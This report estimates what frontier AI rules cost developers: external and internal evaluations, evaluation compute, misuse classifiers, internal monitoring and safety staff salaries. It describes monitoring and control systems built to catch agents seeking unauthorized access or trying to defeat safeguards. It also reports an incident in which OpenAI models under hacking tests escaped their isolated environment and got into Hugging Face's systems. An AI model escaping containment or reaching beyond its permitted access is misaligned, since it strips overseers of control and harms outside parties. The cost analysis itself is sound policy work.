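The paperwork item combines €30,000 for technical documentation with €330,000 for a quality management system, the top of the Commission study's range for a 100-person company starting from nothing. A general-purpose model is more complex than the product in that study, but Article 28b required less than the high-risk rules, and The Future Society assumed that these differences cancel out. The item is probably too high for a developer with several models, because a company sets up a quality management system only once. It may also count some documentation twice, because the €330,000 already included up to €30,000 for documenting the product.

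### Rebuilding the external evaluation

The memo's appendix gives enough detail to reproduce the external figure. Outside experts charge $3,000 a day and work 10 days a month during the evaluation, which comes to $30,000 (about €27,600) a month. To help them, the developer assigns one full-time operations or legal employee on €200,000 a year and half the time of a research scientist on €424,906 a year. Their time costs €34,371 a month. The evaluator also charges €30,000 for support costs, however long the evaluation takes. If the model fails, the developer pays for a second evaluation, which The Future Society assumed the model always passes.

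**External evaluation = (€30,000 + months × (€27,600 + €34,371)) × (1 + chance of a repeat)**

Evaluating a 10^24 model takes one month and costs €91,971. There is a 10 percent chance of a repeat, so the expected cost is €91,971 times 1.1, or €101,168. Evaluating a 10^26 model takes three months and costs €215,913. There is a 90 percent chance of a repeat, so the expected cost is €215,913 times 1.9, or €410,235. Both results are within €35 of the published figures, and the differences come from rounding the exchange rate.

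The inputs are much less certain than this match suggests. Academics and nonprofits such as METR performed most external evaluations in 2023, so there was no market price to use. The Future Society assumed that evaluations would become as routine as product audits once the market matured. It based the flat fee on compliance costs in other industries, which ranged from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. The five examples it listed average €25,600.

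The developer's own staff account for 48 percent of the cost of a three-month evaluation. In the Commission's study, the outside assessor's fee made up 79 percent of the cost of the check. The shares differ mostly because The Future Society assumes that the developer assigns 1.5 well-paid employees to support experts who work only 10 days a month.

### How the ranking changes with model size

For a 10^24 model, internal evaluation and paperwork cost almost the same, and external evaluation costs much less. External evaluation costs four times as much for a 10^26 model, which makes it more expensive than paperwork, whose cost is assumed to stay fixed.

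This change requires both a longer evaluation and a higher chance of failure. External evaluation would cost about €237,500 with three months of work and a 10 percent chance of a repeat, and about €174,700 with one month of work and a 90 percent chance. Both figures are well below the €360,000 for paperwork.

The Future Society justified both assumptions by arguing that more capable models are harder to predict and that poorly understood ones deserve more scrutiny. But it had no record of official assessments from which to estimate a failure rate. For GPT-4, which it placed at about 2 × 10^25 operations, it assumed a one-month evaluation with a 75 percent chance of a repeat, and external evaluation was still the smallest item at 16 percent. The ranking changes only for models larger than any known at the time.

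Internal evaluation is the largest item at every size, but at 10^24 it costs only €2,500 more than paperwork. Removing the €30,000 that may be counted twice would widen this gap without changing the order.

The total rises by 72 percent between the two model sizes while the investment grows 33-fold, so the total falls steeply as a percentage of investment. Applying the Commission study's 17.2 percent to the €1.99 billion model would give €343 million, more than 240 times The Future Society's total.

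### A percentage of what?

The Future Society compared compliance costs with the capital needed to build a model. It estimated that building GPT-4 took €457 million, including €289 million for 25,000 chips and €124 million for networking and other hardware. The estimate also included €41 million for labor, which was half of OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022, and less than €2 million for energy.

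This calculation charges the full purchase price of the hardware to one model and ignores the chips' value afterwards. The group defended this choice by arguing that capital is the bottleneck, because cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters for a frontier training run and leading developers therefore bought their own chips. That makes the percentage a reasonable test of whether a company able to enter the market could also afford to comply. But a developer can reuse the chips for its next model, while it has to pay for evaluation again. Compliance for four 10^26 models built on one cluster would cost €5.7 million, or about 0.28 percent of the original investment.

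The percentage rises much further if compliance is compared with the cost of the training run alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts that cost at $41 million for GPT-4, using data from the research group Epoch AI. The memo's items for GPT-4 add up to about $1.1 million, or 2.7 percent of that cost instead of 0.22 percent. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. Compliance would then be about 1.5 percent instead of 0.07 percent.

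The cost of a training run understates development cost because it leaves out most salaries and the experiments that precede the final run, while the purchase price of a whole cluster is too broad a measure for a single model. For the 10^26 model, choosing one measure over the other changes compliance cost as a percentage of development cost about twentyfold, even though the compliance cost stays the same.

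### The missing items

The memo lists no cost for the computing needed to run models during evaluation. Its estimate for internal evaluation consists entirely of salaries for five people who test a model for up to five months. Its estimate for external evaluation also omits computing, unless the €30,000 flat fee is meant to cover it along with all the evaluator's other support costs.

The estimate also includes no cost for protecting model weights, although Article 28b required appropriate cybersecurity and The Future Society listed this among the article's requirements. The current EU rules also require developers to secure models with systemic risk.

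The memo counts existing red teams as part of its baseline, so the five internal evaluators are in addition to the people who already test models at each company. The Future Society also excluded private beta testing and the fine-tuning that filters harmful speech. This is a legitimate way to estimate incremental cost, but the memo doesn't give the size or cost of the existing teams, so its figures cannot be converted into a full direct cost. A developer without a red team would have to pay for one as well.

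The memo also leaves out the cost of fixing a model that fails its external evaluation, though it includes the cost of a second evaluation. The developer might have to fine-tune the model again, build new safeguards or repeat part of the training. This is a serious gap for the largest models, because The Future Society expected 90 percent of them to fail the first time.

The estimate does not include separate costs for smaller duties. Article 28b would have required developers to examine their data sources for bias and to publish a summary of copyrighted training material. Some of this work could fall under technical documentation, but €30,000 would not pay for much analysis of a data set drawn from a large part of the internet.

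### Multiplying the total by ten

If every cost figure for the 10^26 model were ten times too low, the total would be €14.1 million, still only 0.71 percent of the €1.99 billion investment. By The Future Society's own measure, its conclusion that a developer could afford the duties it priced would still hold despite very large errors in salaries, fees and working time. The same total would, however, be about 15 percent of the cost of the $100 million training run.

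Multiplying the memo's estimate cannot correct for the missing items, because the estimate counts them as zero. If, hypothetically, evaluation compute and weight security together cost €18.5 million for this model, adding them to the memo's original €1.4 million would bring the total to €19.9 million, or 1 percent of investment. About 93 percent of that total would go to items that the memo does not price, even though the total might still look negligible next to the investment. Internal evaluation, the memo's largest item, would fall to 3 percent of the total.

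When the investment is nearly €2 billion, a large omitted cost can still be a small percentage of it. The memo's result is better evidence that a frontier developer can afford some additional testing and paperwork than that these are its main compliance costs.

### Estimates since 2023

No itemized estimate of the cost of following the EU Code of Practice appears to exist. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the Code says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article instead cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance for a high-risk system costs roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year afterwards. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still uses the 17 percent and €400,000 figures from the earlier debate about high-risk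 systems.

The German government's bill to implement the AI Act, published as the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), puts the compliance cost for business at zero. The government reasons that companies' duties come directly from the EU regulation, so the German law adds none. Public authorities face about €49 million a year in added costs. The zero is correct for the national law but does not measure what the AI Act costs a developer.

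In the United States, the FRONTIER Act does not appear to have an itemized cost estimate either. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 estimates the state's own expenses, including $2.5 million for contractors, planning and staff to prepare a required report.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an American Enterprise Institute op-ed criticizing the state's RAISE Act, Rinehart (2025) asked several AI chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart objected that the bill would turn a technical problem into a bureaucratic burden, and took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable its costs were.

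The range may reflect the method as much as the bill. Rinehart tried the same approach on a proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers in an earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). The official estimate worked out at 333 hours per company, while three chatbots gave 280, 380 and 1,140. Rinehart concluded that official figures might be too optimistic, although one chatbot's answer was below the official number and another was close to it. None of the chatbots had records of how long the work takes, and Rinehart called all such estimates "heroic".

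*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a chatbot analysis of the RAISE bill, breaks the hours down by duty. Its author and its connection to Rinehart's op-ed are unconfirmed, but its first-year total of 2,100 to 2,800 hours is close to the top of the op-ed's range. The largest items are writing the safety protocol, at 400 to 600 hours, and legal and compliance infrastructure, at 400 to 500. It estimates 300 to 400 hours for preparing for and managing the annual audit, and 100 to 150 for incident reporting. The stated totals are too high. The eight items add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours for the first year, and to 800 to 1,115 for later years, where the stated total is 1,200 to 1,600.

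These hours also apply to the June 2025 version of the bill, which required annual third-party audits. The final act dropped that requirement.

Even so, Rinehart's hours imply a smaller paperwork bill than The Future Society's. At the memo's salary of €200,000 and an assumed 1,800 working hours a year, his first-year range would cost about €119,000 to €312,000. The Future Society allowed €360,000 for documentation and quality management alone. The two sides disagreed about whether the rules were worthwhile, but both expected the paperwork to cost a frontier developer a few hundred thousand euros at most. Neither the memo nor the itemized chatbot analysis includes evaluation compute or the equipment needed to secure model weights.

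Advances in AI could reduce the staff time needed for compliance. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI agents will be able to run evaluations, carry out some red-teaming, file transparency reports and correspond with regulators. They could not physically guard a data center or replace tests that need human participants. Most of the costs in The Future Society's memo and Rinehart's op-ed are for office work, so they are among the most likely to fall. Automated evaluations would still need computing power, and cheaper labor could lead developers to run more of them.

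## Measured computing costs of evaluations and safeguards

The Future Society's memo left out the computing cost of evaluations, but researchers have since published the cost of thousands of test runs. These tests cover general skills such as coding, research and web browsing, not the catastrophic risks named in frontier rules, so their costs are only a proxy for what a developer pays to run its own tests for dangerous abilities. Developers that run safeguards alongside a model after release also pay for that computing, and the cost grows with the model's use.

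### What the money buys

AI companies charge customers who use their models through an application programming interface (API) by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. They charge more for tokens written than for tokens read. In a simple test, the model reads a question and writes one answer. In an agentic evaluation, it works in many steps and usually rereads its earlier work at each one, so a single task can take millions of tokens.

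An agent also needs a place to run, such as an isolated computer with software tools and sometimes its own graphics chip (GPU). Evaluators then have to grade the result, often with a second model. They also have to repeat the test, because an agent may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next.

PaperBench, a test from OpenAI, shows how the first three items add up. An agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a grading model checks its work against 8,316 criteria. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an April article connected with the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, gives these prices for OpenAI's o1 model:

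| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's tokens | 20 papers × $400 | $8,000 |
| Tool environment | 20 papers × 12 GPU-hours × $1.50 | $360 |
| Grading | 20 papers × $66 | $1,320 |
| **One full pass** | | **$9,680** |

The article rounds the total to about $9,500, which assumes grading by a small, cheap model. Using o1 as the grader raises the grading cost to about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all the papers, twice the cost of the agent's own tokens.

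Hardware makes up a larger share of the cost when the agent has to train models itself. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and has a GPU for 24 hours in each. The 1,800 GPU-hours cost $2,700, about half of the $5,500 total, so cheaper tokens would reduce only the other half. Tests of this kind measure how well AI can do AI research, which Rep. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would make a subject of disclosure and audit.

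### The April 2026 accounts

The largest set of public figures comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs agents under standard conditions and records their costs. HAL's 21,730 runs, each one attempt at one task, covered nine models and nine benchmarks. They cost about $40,000 in total, an average of $1.84 per run. An independent reproduction cost $46,000.

The average hides a wide range. These are the lowest and highest prices for taking one agent through a whole benchmark once:

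| Benchmark | Tasks | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | $0.31 | $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing the results of 45 papers | $2 | $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | Research questions that require tools | $7.80 | $2,829 |

Part of the spread comes from the price of the model. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, 150 times what Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and organizes its steps, also affects the cost. In a $22,000 experiment, another group, Exgentic, found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks.

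Spending more does not reliably produce a better measurement. The $2,829 GAIA run used OpenAI's o3 and got 28.5 percent of the answers right, while a different agent got 57.6 percent right for $1,686. On Online Mind2Web, one agent scored 40 percent for $1,577 and another scored 42 percent for $171. A developer that chooses its scaffold well can cut its bill severalfold without weakening the test, and a cost estimate that ignores this choice can be wrong by the same factor.

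Most of these prices are for a single attempt at each task. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an agent's score on one customer-service benchmark can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent if it has to succeed eight times in a row. Eight runs would cost about $320,000 for the HAL set and about $76,000 for PaperBench.

Safety tests need repetition for a different reason. An attacker can keep trying, so an evaluator looking for a dangerous ability needs to know whether the model can ever succeed. If a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt, a single run will miss the ability nine times out of ten, while eight independent runs have a 57 percent chance of finding it.

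The models behind these figures are old by industry standards. OpenAI has replaced o1 and o3 with several newer generations, and its own tests have grown. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to look for misaligned behavior, about two and a half times the total number of HAL runs. At HAL's average price per run, one pass through those tasks would cost about $99,000, although real coding sessions may be much longer than HAL's tasks.

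### Why agentic tests are hard to shorten

Evaluators can now run simple question-and-answer tests much more cheaply. When Stanford researchers published HELM, a large set of such tests, in 2022, running it on 30 models cost roughly $100,000. Researchers later found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group used 100 questions to estimate scores on a 14,000-question benchmark, with an error of about 2 percent.

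These savings are possible because most questions in a large test add little information. Good models answer the easy questions correctly, weak models miss the hard ones, and a small subset of questions distinguishes the models. Once evaluators have identified that subset, they can skip the rest.

In an agentic test, each task is expensive to run and its outcome varies from run to run. Dropping tasks saves money but makes the average result noisier. The best available method keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved 30 to 70 percent of the time, which reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. There is no general method for reducing the cost of tests in which the agent trains a model.

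A developer testing for catastrophic risk may not get even this modest saving. The method preserves the ranking of models, but a developer applying a safety framework needs to know whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. The method is also designed to discard the tasks that earlier models almost never solved, which is where a new dangerous ability would first appear.

### Larger token budgets

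Every agentic test needs a limit on how many tokens the agent may use. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied how much that limit affects the result. AISI raised the token budget in steps and recorded how performance changed, whereas an ordinary evaluation gives one score at one budget. The study used public benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare, along with AISI's own set of narrow cybersecurity tasks.

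Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering by about 25 percent. On mathematics and academic questions, where the maximum was 5 million tokens, the gain was about 22 percent. On the healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when it gets weak feedback or none.

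The cybersecurity results matter most for frontier rules. Agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks required up to 50 million. One longer exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. At the current frontier, the estimate was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A developer using the smaller budget would therefore understate the horizon by a factor of about seven. The error is largest for the newest models, which gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

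The cost of removing this error depends on the model. At Claude Opus 4.1's input price, an attempt that reads 2.5 million tokens costs $37.50 and one that reads 50 million costs $750. Eight attempts at each of the 78 cybersecurity tasks in AISI's analysis would cost $23,400 with the smaller token budget and $468,000 with the larger. Both sums are rough, because they assume that every attempt uses its whole budget, and they omit the higher price of output tokens and the discount that companies give for rereading the same text.

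Longer tasks will raise the cost further. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. The relationship varies a lot from task to task, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering.

The FRONTIER Act does not set a token budget. If the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks included one, it could change the cost of testing more than the choice of benchmarks would. To limit the expense, AISI is working on finding the smallest budget that still gives an informative result and on predicting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

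### Two price trends

The price of matching an earlier AI result falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

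*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found a slower decline, of 5 to 10 times a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. Its figures for science and mathematics are fairly solid, but its software engineering estimate uses only 13 data points and has a 90 percent confidence interval that runs from a 32-fold yearly fall to a small rise. Epoch AI's earlier *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimated a decline of 5 to 10 times a year. It added that the decline may look faster on benchmarks than it is in practice, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks.

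The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the newest models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. If the price of a given amount of reasoning falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much reasoning, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. This estimate is the less certain of the two, because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

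AISI's data suggest the same trend. In earlier work with a fixed budget, the institute estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks double every 4.7 months, or grow almost sixfold in a year. If the number of tokens needed continues to rise with task length at the measured rate, testing at the limit of a model's ability will take about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. Efficiency gains and cheaper tokens would offset some of the added cost.

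Applied to a test suite that costs $10,000 today, the two trends give very different prices a year from now:

| What the developer tests | Yearly change | Price after one year |
|---|---|---|
| The same level of ability, at Epoch AI's rate | 13 times cheaper | About $770 |
| The same level of ability, at the rate in *The Price of Progress* | 5 to 10 times cheaper | $1,000 to $2,000 |
| The best model available at the time | 3 to 18 times more expensive | $30,000 to $180,000 |

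Developers subject to frontier rules fall mostly in the last row, because the rules apply to new models and call for tests before release. That is also when a given ability is most expensive to run. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance at first falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. A regulator that waited a year could run the same test for a small fraction of the price, but the model would already be in use.

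In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI said that thorough and timely evaluation of new reasoning models might cost millions of dollars a year, while the abilities it uncovers soon become cheap enough for many people to use.

### An illustrative evaluation bill

No developer has published its full evaluation bill, but the prices above are enough to construct a hypothetical one:

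**Evaluation compute = test suites × price per pass × repeats × model versions**

Suppose a developer uses 10 evaluation suites that cost $10,000 per run, roughly the price of PaperBench. It runs each suite eight times on each of three versions of the model, such as an early version, one without safeguards and the final release. The total is 10 × $10,000 × 8 × 3, or **$2.4 million**. With ten times the token budget, it could reach **$24 million**, an upper limit that assumes every run uses all the extra tokens and that tokens make up the whole price. Both totals cover one release, so a company with four major releases a year would pay up to $96 million.

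The EvalEval article compares evaluation with frontier training runs that cost $50 million to $100 million, but current spending is far higher. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. About a quarter of its computing capacity serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*. If spending is split the same way, research and training cost about $30 billion a year.

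| Compared with | $2.4 million | $24 million |
|---|---|---|
| One $100 million training run | 2.4% | 24% |
| Yearly AI spending at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier ($333 million) | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| Yearly AI spending at the bottom of the very large tier ($3.3 billion) | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's research and training compute ($30 billion a year) | 0.008% | 0.08% |

Even the larger bill is tiny for Anthropic, but it would be a serious expense for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer. Four such releases would take more than a quarter of that company's annual AI spending. The burden depends on how quickly testing costs grow compared with budgets. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Testing costs would not outgrow those budgets if they tripled every year, but they would soon stop being negligible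 if they rose 18-fold.

The cost of evaluations can be compared with researchers' ordinary use of AI. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at API prices, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. At $7,000 a day, a researcher would use about $1.7 million over 240 working days. The smaller evaluation bill is less than the yearly AI use of two such researchers, and the larger one is equal to that of about 14.

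The law would not cause all of this spending. Developers run coding and research benchmarks anyway to find out whether a new model is better than the last one, but testing whether a model can help with biological weapons has little commercial use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers file itemized accounts that identify work done only to reduce risks to society. The proposal aims to keep such work from pushing a company over a regulatory threshold, as it could under the FRONTIER Act. These accounts would also give analysts their first reliable figures for the share of testing that a rule causes.

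### Retail prices and a developer's own cost

All the benchmark prices above are retail prices. A developer testing its own model pays for chips, electricity and data centers, but not for the profit margin included in the retail price.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the difference. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. If a quarter of its nearly $10 billion in compute spending served customers, it spent about $2.5 billion on compute to serve them, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At this rate, the $2.4 million evaluation would cost Anthropic about $350,000 and the $24 million one about $3.5 million. The estimate is crude because some revenue comes from subscriptions, which do not charge by the token, and test runs may use chips less efficiently than ordinary traffic.

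A shortage of chips raises computing costs. When demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity, the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing at well above its usual contract prices. A developer that had to rent extra chips for an evaluation would pay those higher prices. If it instead used chips that were serving customers, it would lose sales, which do not count as a direct compliance cost.

Outside evaluators generally pay the retail price unless the developer gives them free access. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for nearly the same runs, because few of them publish detailed results that others could reuse.

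### Safeguards that run with every request

A developer pays for an evaluation once per model version, but it pays to run a misuse classifier, a program that checks requests and answers for signs of dangerous use, for as long as the model is in service. The House bill would require a classifier only if the developer had committed to using one in its own framework.

The cost of a classifier built from a language model depends on the tokens it handles, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets out:

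**Cost per conversation = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price**

The number of tokens a monitor reads depends heavily on its design. In a conversation of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 50,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation after every new message reads about 2.5 million, roughly 50 times as many. Smaller monitors cost less per token, but their accuracy varies. In the paper's tests, a very small model worked well on one data set but clearly worse on another.

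Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a monitor as capable as the model could double the cost of running the model. They studied a cheaper tool called a probe, a small classifier that uses the calculations a model has already made while processing a request. The probes detected cyber misuse about as well as a language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The best results came from a two-stage system in which the probe handled clear cases and passed uncertain ones to a language model. This system made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

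Anthropic's costs fell in a similar way. Its first constitutional classifiers, trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, increased compute costs by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates this overhead by applying Anthropic's API prices to the tokens each classifier would read and write, rather than taking it from a metered bill. A later design that read requests and answers together worked better but needed 50 percent more compute.

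The successor also has two stages. A probe checks all traffic, and a stronger classifier examines only what the probe flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1 percent if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the design that read requests and answers together. The two figures are consistent. If that design added 50 percent more compute than the original classifiers, its overhead was about 36 percent, and a fortieth of that is 0.9 percent.

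One percent is still a lot of money at a frontier developer's scale. A quarter of Anthropic's $40 billion yearly compute spending gives an inference bill, meaning the cost of running models for customers, of about $10 billion:

| Safeguard | Published overhead | Yearly cost on a $10 billion inference bill |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor as capable as the model | Up to 100% | Up to $10 billion |
| Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers | 23.7% | $2.37 billion |
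| Anthropic's successor system | About 1% | $100 million |

The safeguard's $100 million cost is about four times the $24 million evaluation bill, and nearly 30 times what that evaluation would cost at Anthropic's estimated internal prices. It is almost half of CBO's $214 million threshold for the whole private sector. For a company with less traffic, the evaluation can cost more than the safeguard, since 1 percent of a $100 million inference bill is $1 million.

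The calculation assumes the classifiers cover all customer traffic, so a company that applies them only to its most capable models would pay less. The percentage could be higher for smaller models, because a second-stage classifier of the same size would cost more relative to the model it protects. The overhead also excludes the cost of building the classifiers. For probes, Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on long inputs cost more than ten times as much, so they looked for designs that did not need it.

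A federal rule would not add most of the $100 million to Anthropic's costs, because the company developed its classifiers without such a rule and has already used the newer system on customer traffic. A competitor without classifiers would pay the full amount. A rule that required a particular technology could also be costly, since one written around the first-generation classifiers would have kept a 23.7 percent overhead in place after a 1 percent alternative existed.

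### Monitoring models inside the company

Developers also monitor models that customers never see. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Investigating a single serious incident can therefore cost more in computing than the $2.4 million evaluation.

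OpenAI responded by isolating its test environments more strictly and monitoring much more of its internal work. Small classifiers check every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads.

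This monitoring also makes evaluations more expensive, because it covers tests in which capable models use tools. A 20 percent overhead would raise the $2.4 million bill to about $2.9 million and the $24 million bill to $28.8 million.

Training adds much more. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that earn a reward, so much of the computing goes into running the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its compute it monitors, and that the company says it will not pass the cost on to customers. For a hypothetical developer that spends $30 billion a year on research and training compute, monitoring at that 20% rate would cost $600 million if a tenth of the spending were monitored inference, and $3 billion if half were.

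OpenAI's 20 percent overhead is far higher than the 1 percent that Anthropic gives for its customer classifiers, but the two systems do different work. Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous content in a conversation. OpenAI's investigators follow an agent's reasoning and actions through long tasks, looking for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. Anthropic's experience suggests that the 20 percent could fall as the system matures, but the amount of computing it covers is growing. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings by November.

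None of the frontier laws sets a minimum level of internal monitoring, and a developer could write the FRONTIER Act's quarterly risk summaries without checking every token. OpenAI's monitoring is therefore part of its baseline. If the minimum requirements for frameworks made such monitoring compulsory, a developer that does not yet do it could spend more on computing for that monitoring than for all its pre-release tests.

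## Payroll evidence on safety and red-teaming staff

To comply with frontier AI rules, developers also have to pay staff to decide what to test a model for, interpret the results and act on them. No developer appears to publish its total pay for safety staff. But job postings list salary ranges, Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives the cost of its whole workforce, and the British and American governments publish the budgets of bodies that do similar testing.

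### The work a rule creates

The work starts with threat modelling, which identifies the abilities that matter by tracing how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe, or how a model could escape control. OpenAI's job posting *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* (2026) describes a specialist who would do this for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, and check that tests and safeguards cover each threat. Researchers then design the tests. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks dangerous abilities, advertised research posts in *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* (2026) and *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026).

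Red-teaming requires experts in the dangerous field being tested. OpenAI wanted its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to have at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The specialist plans tests, recruits outside experts and runs a bounty program that rewards researchers for their findings. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role involves experiments that draw out a model's hacking abilities and exercises that pit AI defenders against AI attackers.

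Staff also read transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test, because a score alone doesn't show whether the model lacked an ability or a tool broke. Others write the risk reports, check a launch against the law and respond to incidents. Some of this work comes with each new model, and some continues between releases:

| Work | For each new model | Between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Check whether new abilities create new threats | Update threat models and forecasts |
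| Test design | Replace tests that have become too easy | Build new tests and the software to run them |
| Expert red-teaming | Look for dangerous help before release | Test products in use, run bounties |
| Reading transcripts | Review the test runs | Review suspicious activity |
| Risk reports | Write, review and publish | Quarterly summaries, framework updates |
| Legal review | Check the report and the launch | Follow changes in the rules |
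| Incident response | – | Continuous |

Frontier developers release models too often to rely on contractors for the work in the middle column, as a company releasing one model every two years could. Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a "continuous cycle" of evaluations, risk reports, safeguard checks and board approvals, and increasingly frequent launches. The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own safety framework. The manager would track which obligations each model triggers and assemble the safeguard and security reviews before each launch.

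Developers need permanent incident-response staff even if they rarely release models, because the FRONTIER Act would give them as little as 24 hours to report an incident. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. A large company can spread this cost over its other security and abuse work. Anthropic, for example, already hires for such work (*Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm*, 2026).

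### What the specialists earn

Two more Anthropic posts help to fill in the pay scale. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is for someone who attacks the company's products to find weaknesses before criminals do, and Anthropic also advertised for a lead for the Frontier Red Team's cyber work. These are the posted salaries, all from 2026:

| Company | Post | Yearly salary | Midpoint |
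|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | $485,000–$690,000 | $587,500 |
| Anthropic | Researcher, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | $320,000–$850,000 | $585,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, biological and chemical risks | $310,000–$460,000 | $385,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, cybersecurity risks | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
| Anthropic | Red-team engineer | $320,000–$405,000 | $362,500 |
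| OpenAI | Threat modeler | $325,000 | $325,000 |
| OpenAI | Biosafety red-teaming specialist | $158,400–$320,000 | $239,200 |
| Anthropic | Program manager, safety framework | $190,000–$235,000 | $212,500 |

The average midpoint is about $383,000. Cyber researchers earn the most, probably because other technology companies also value their skills. The program manager, whose work is closest to what is usually called compliance, earns the least. A rule that mainly required reports would therefore cost less per employee than one that required new tests.

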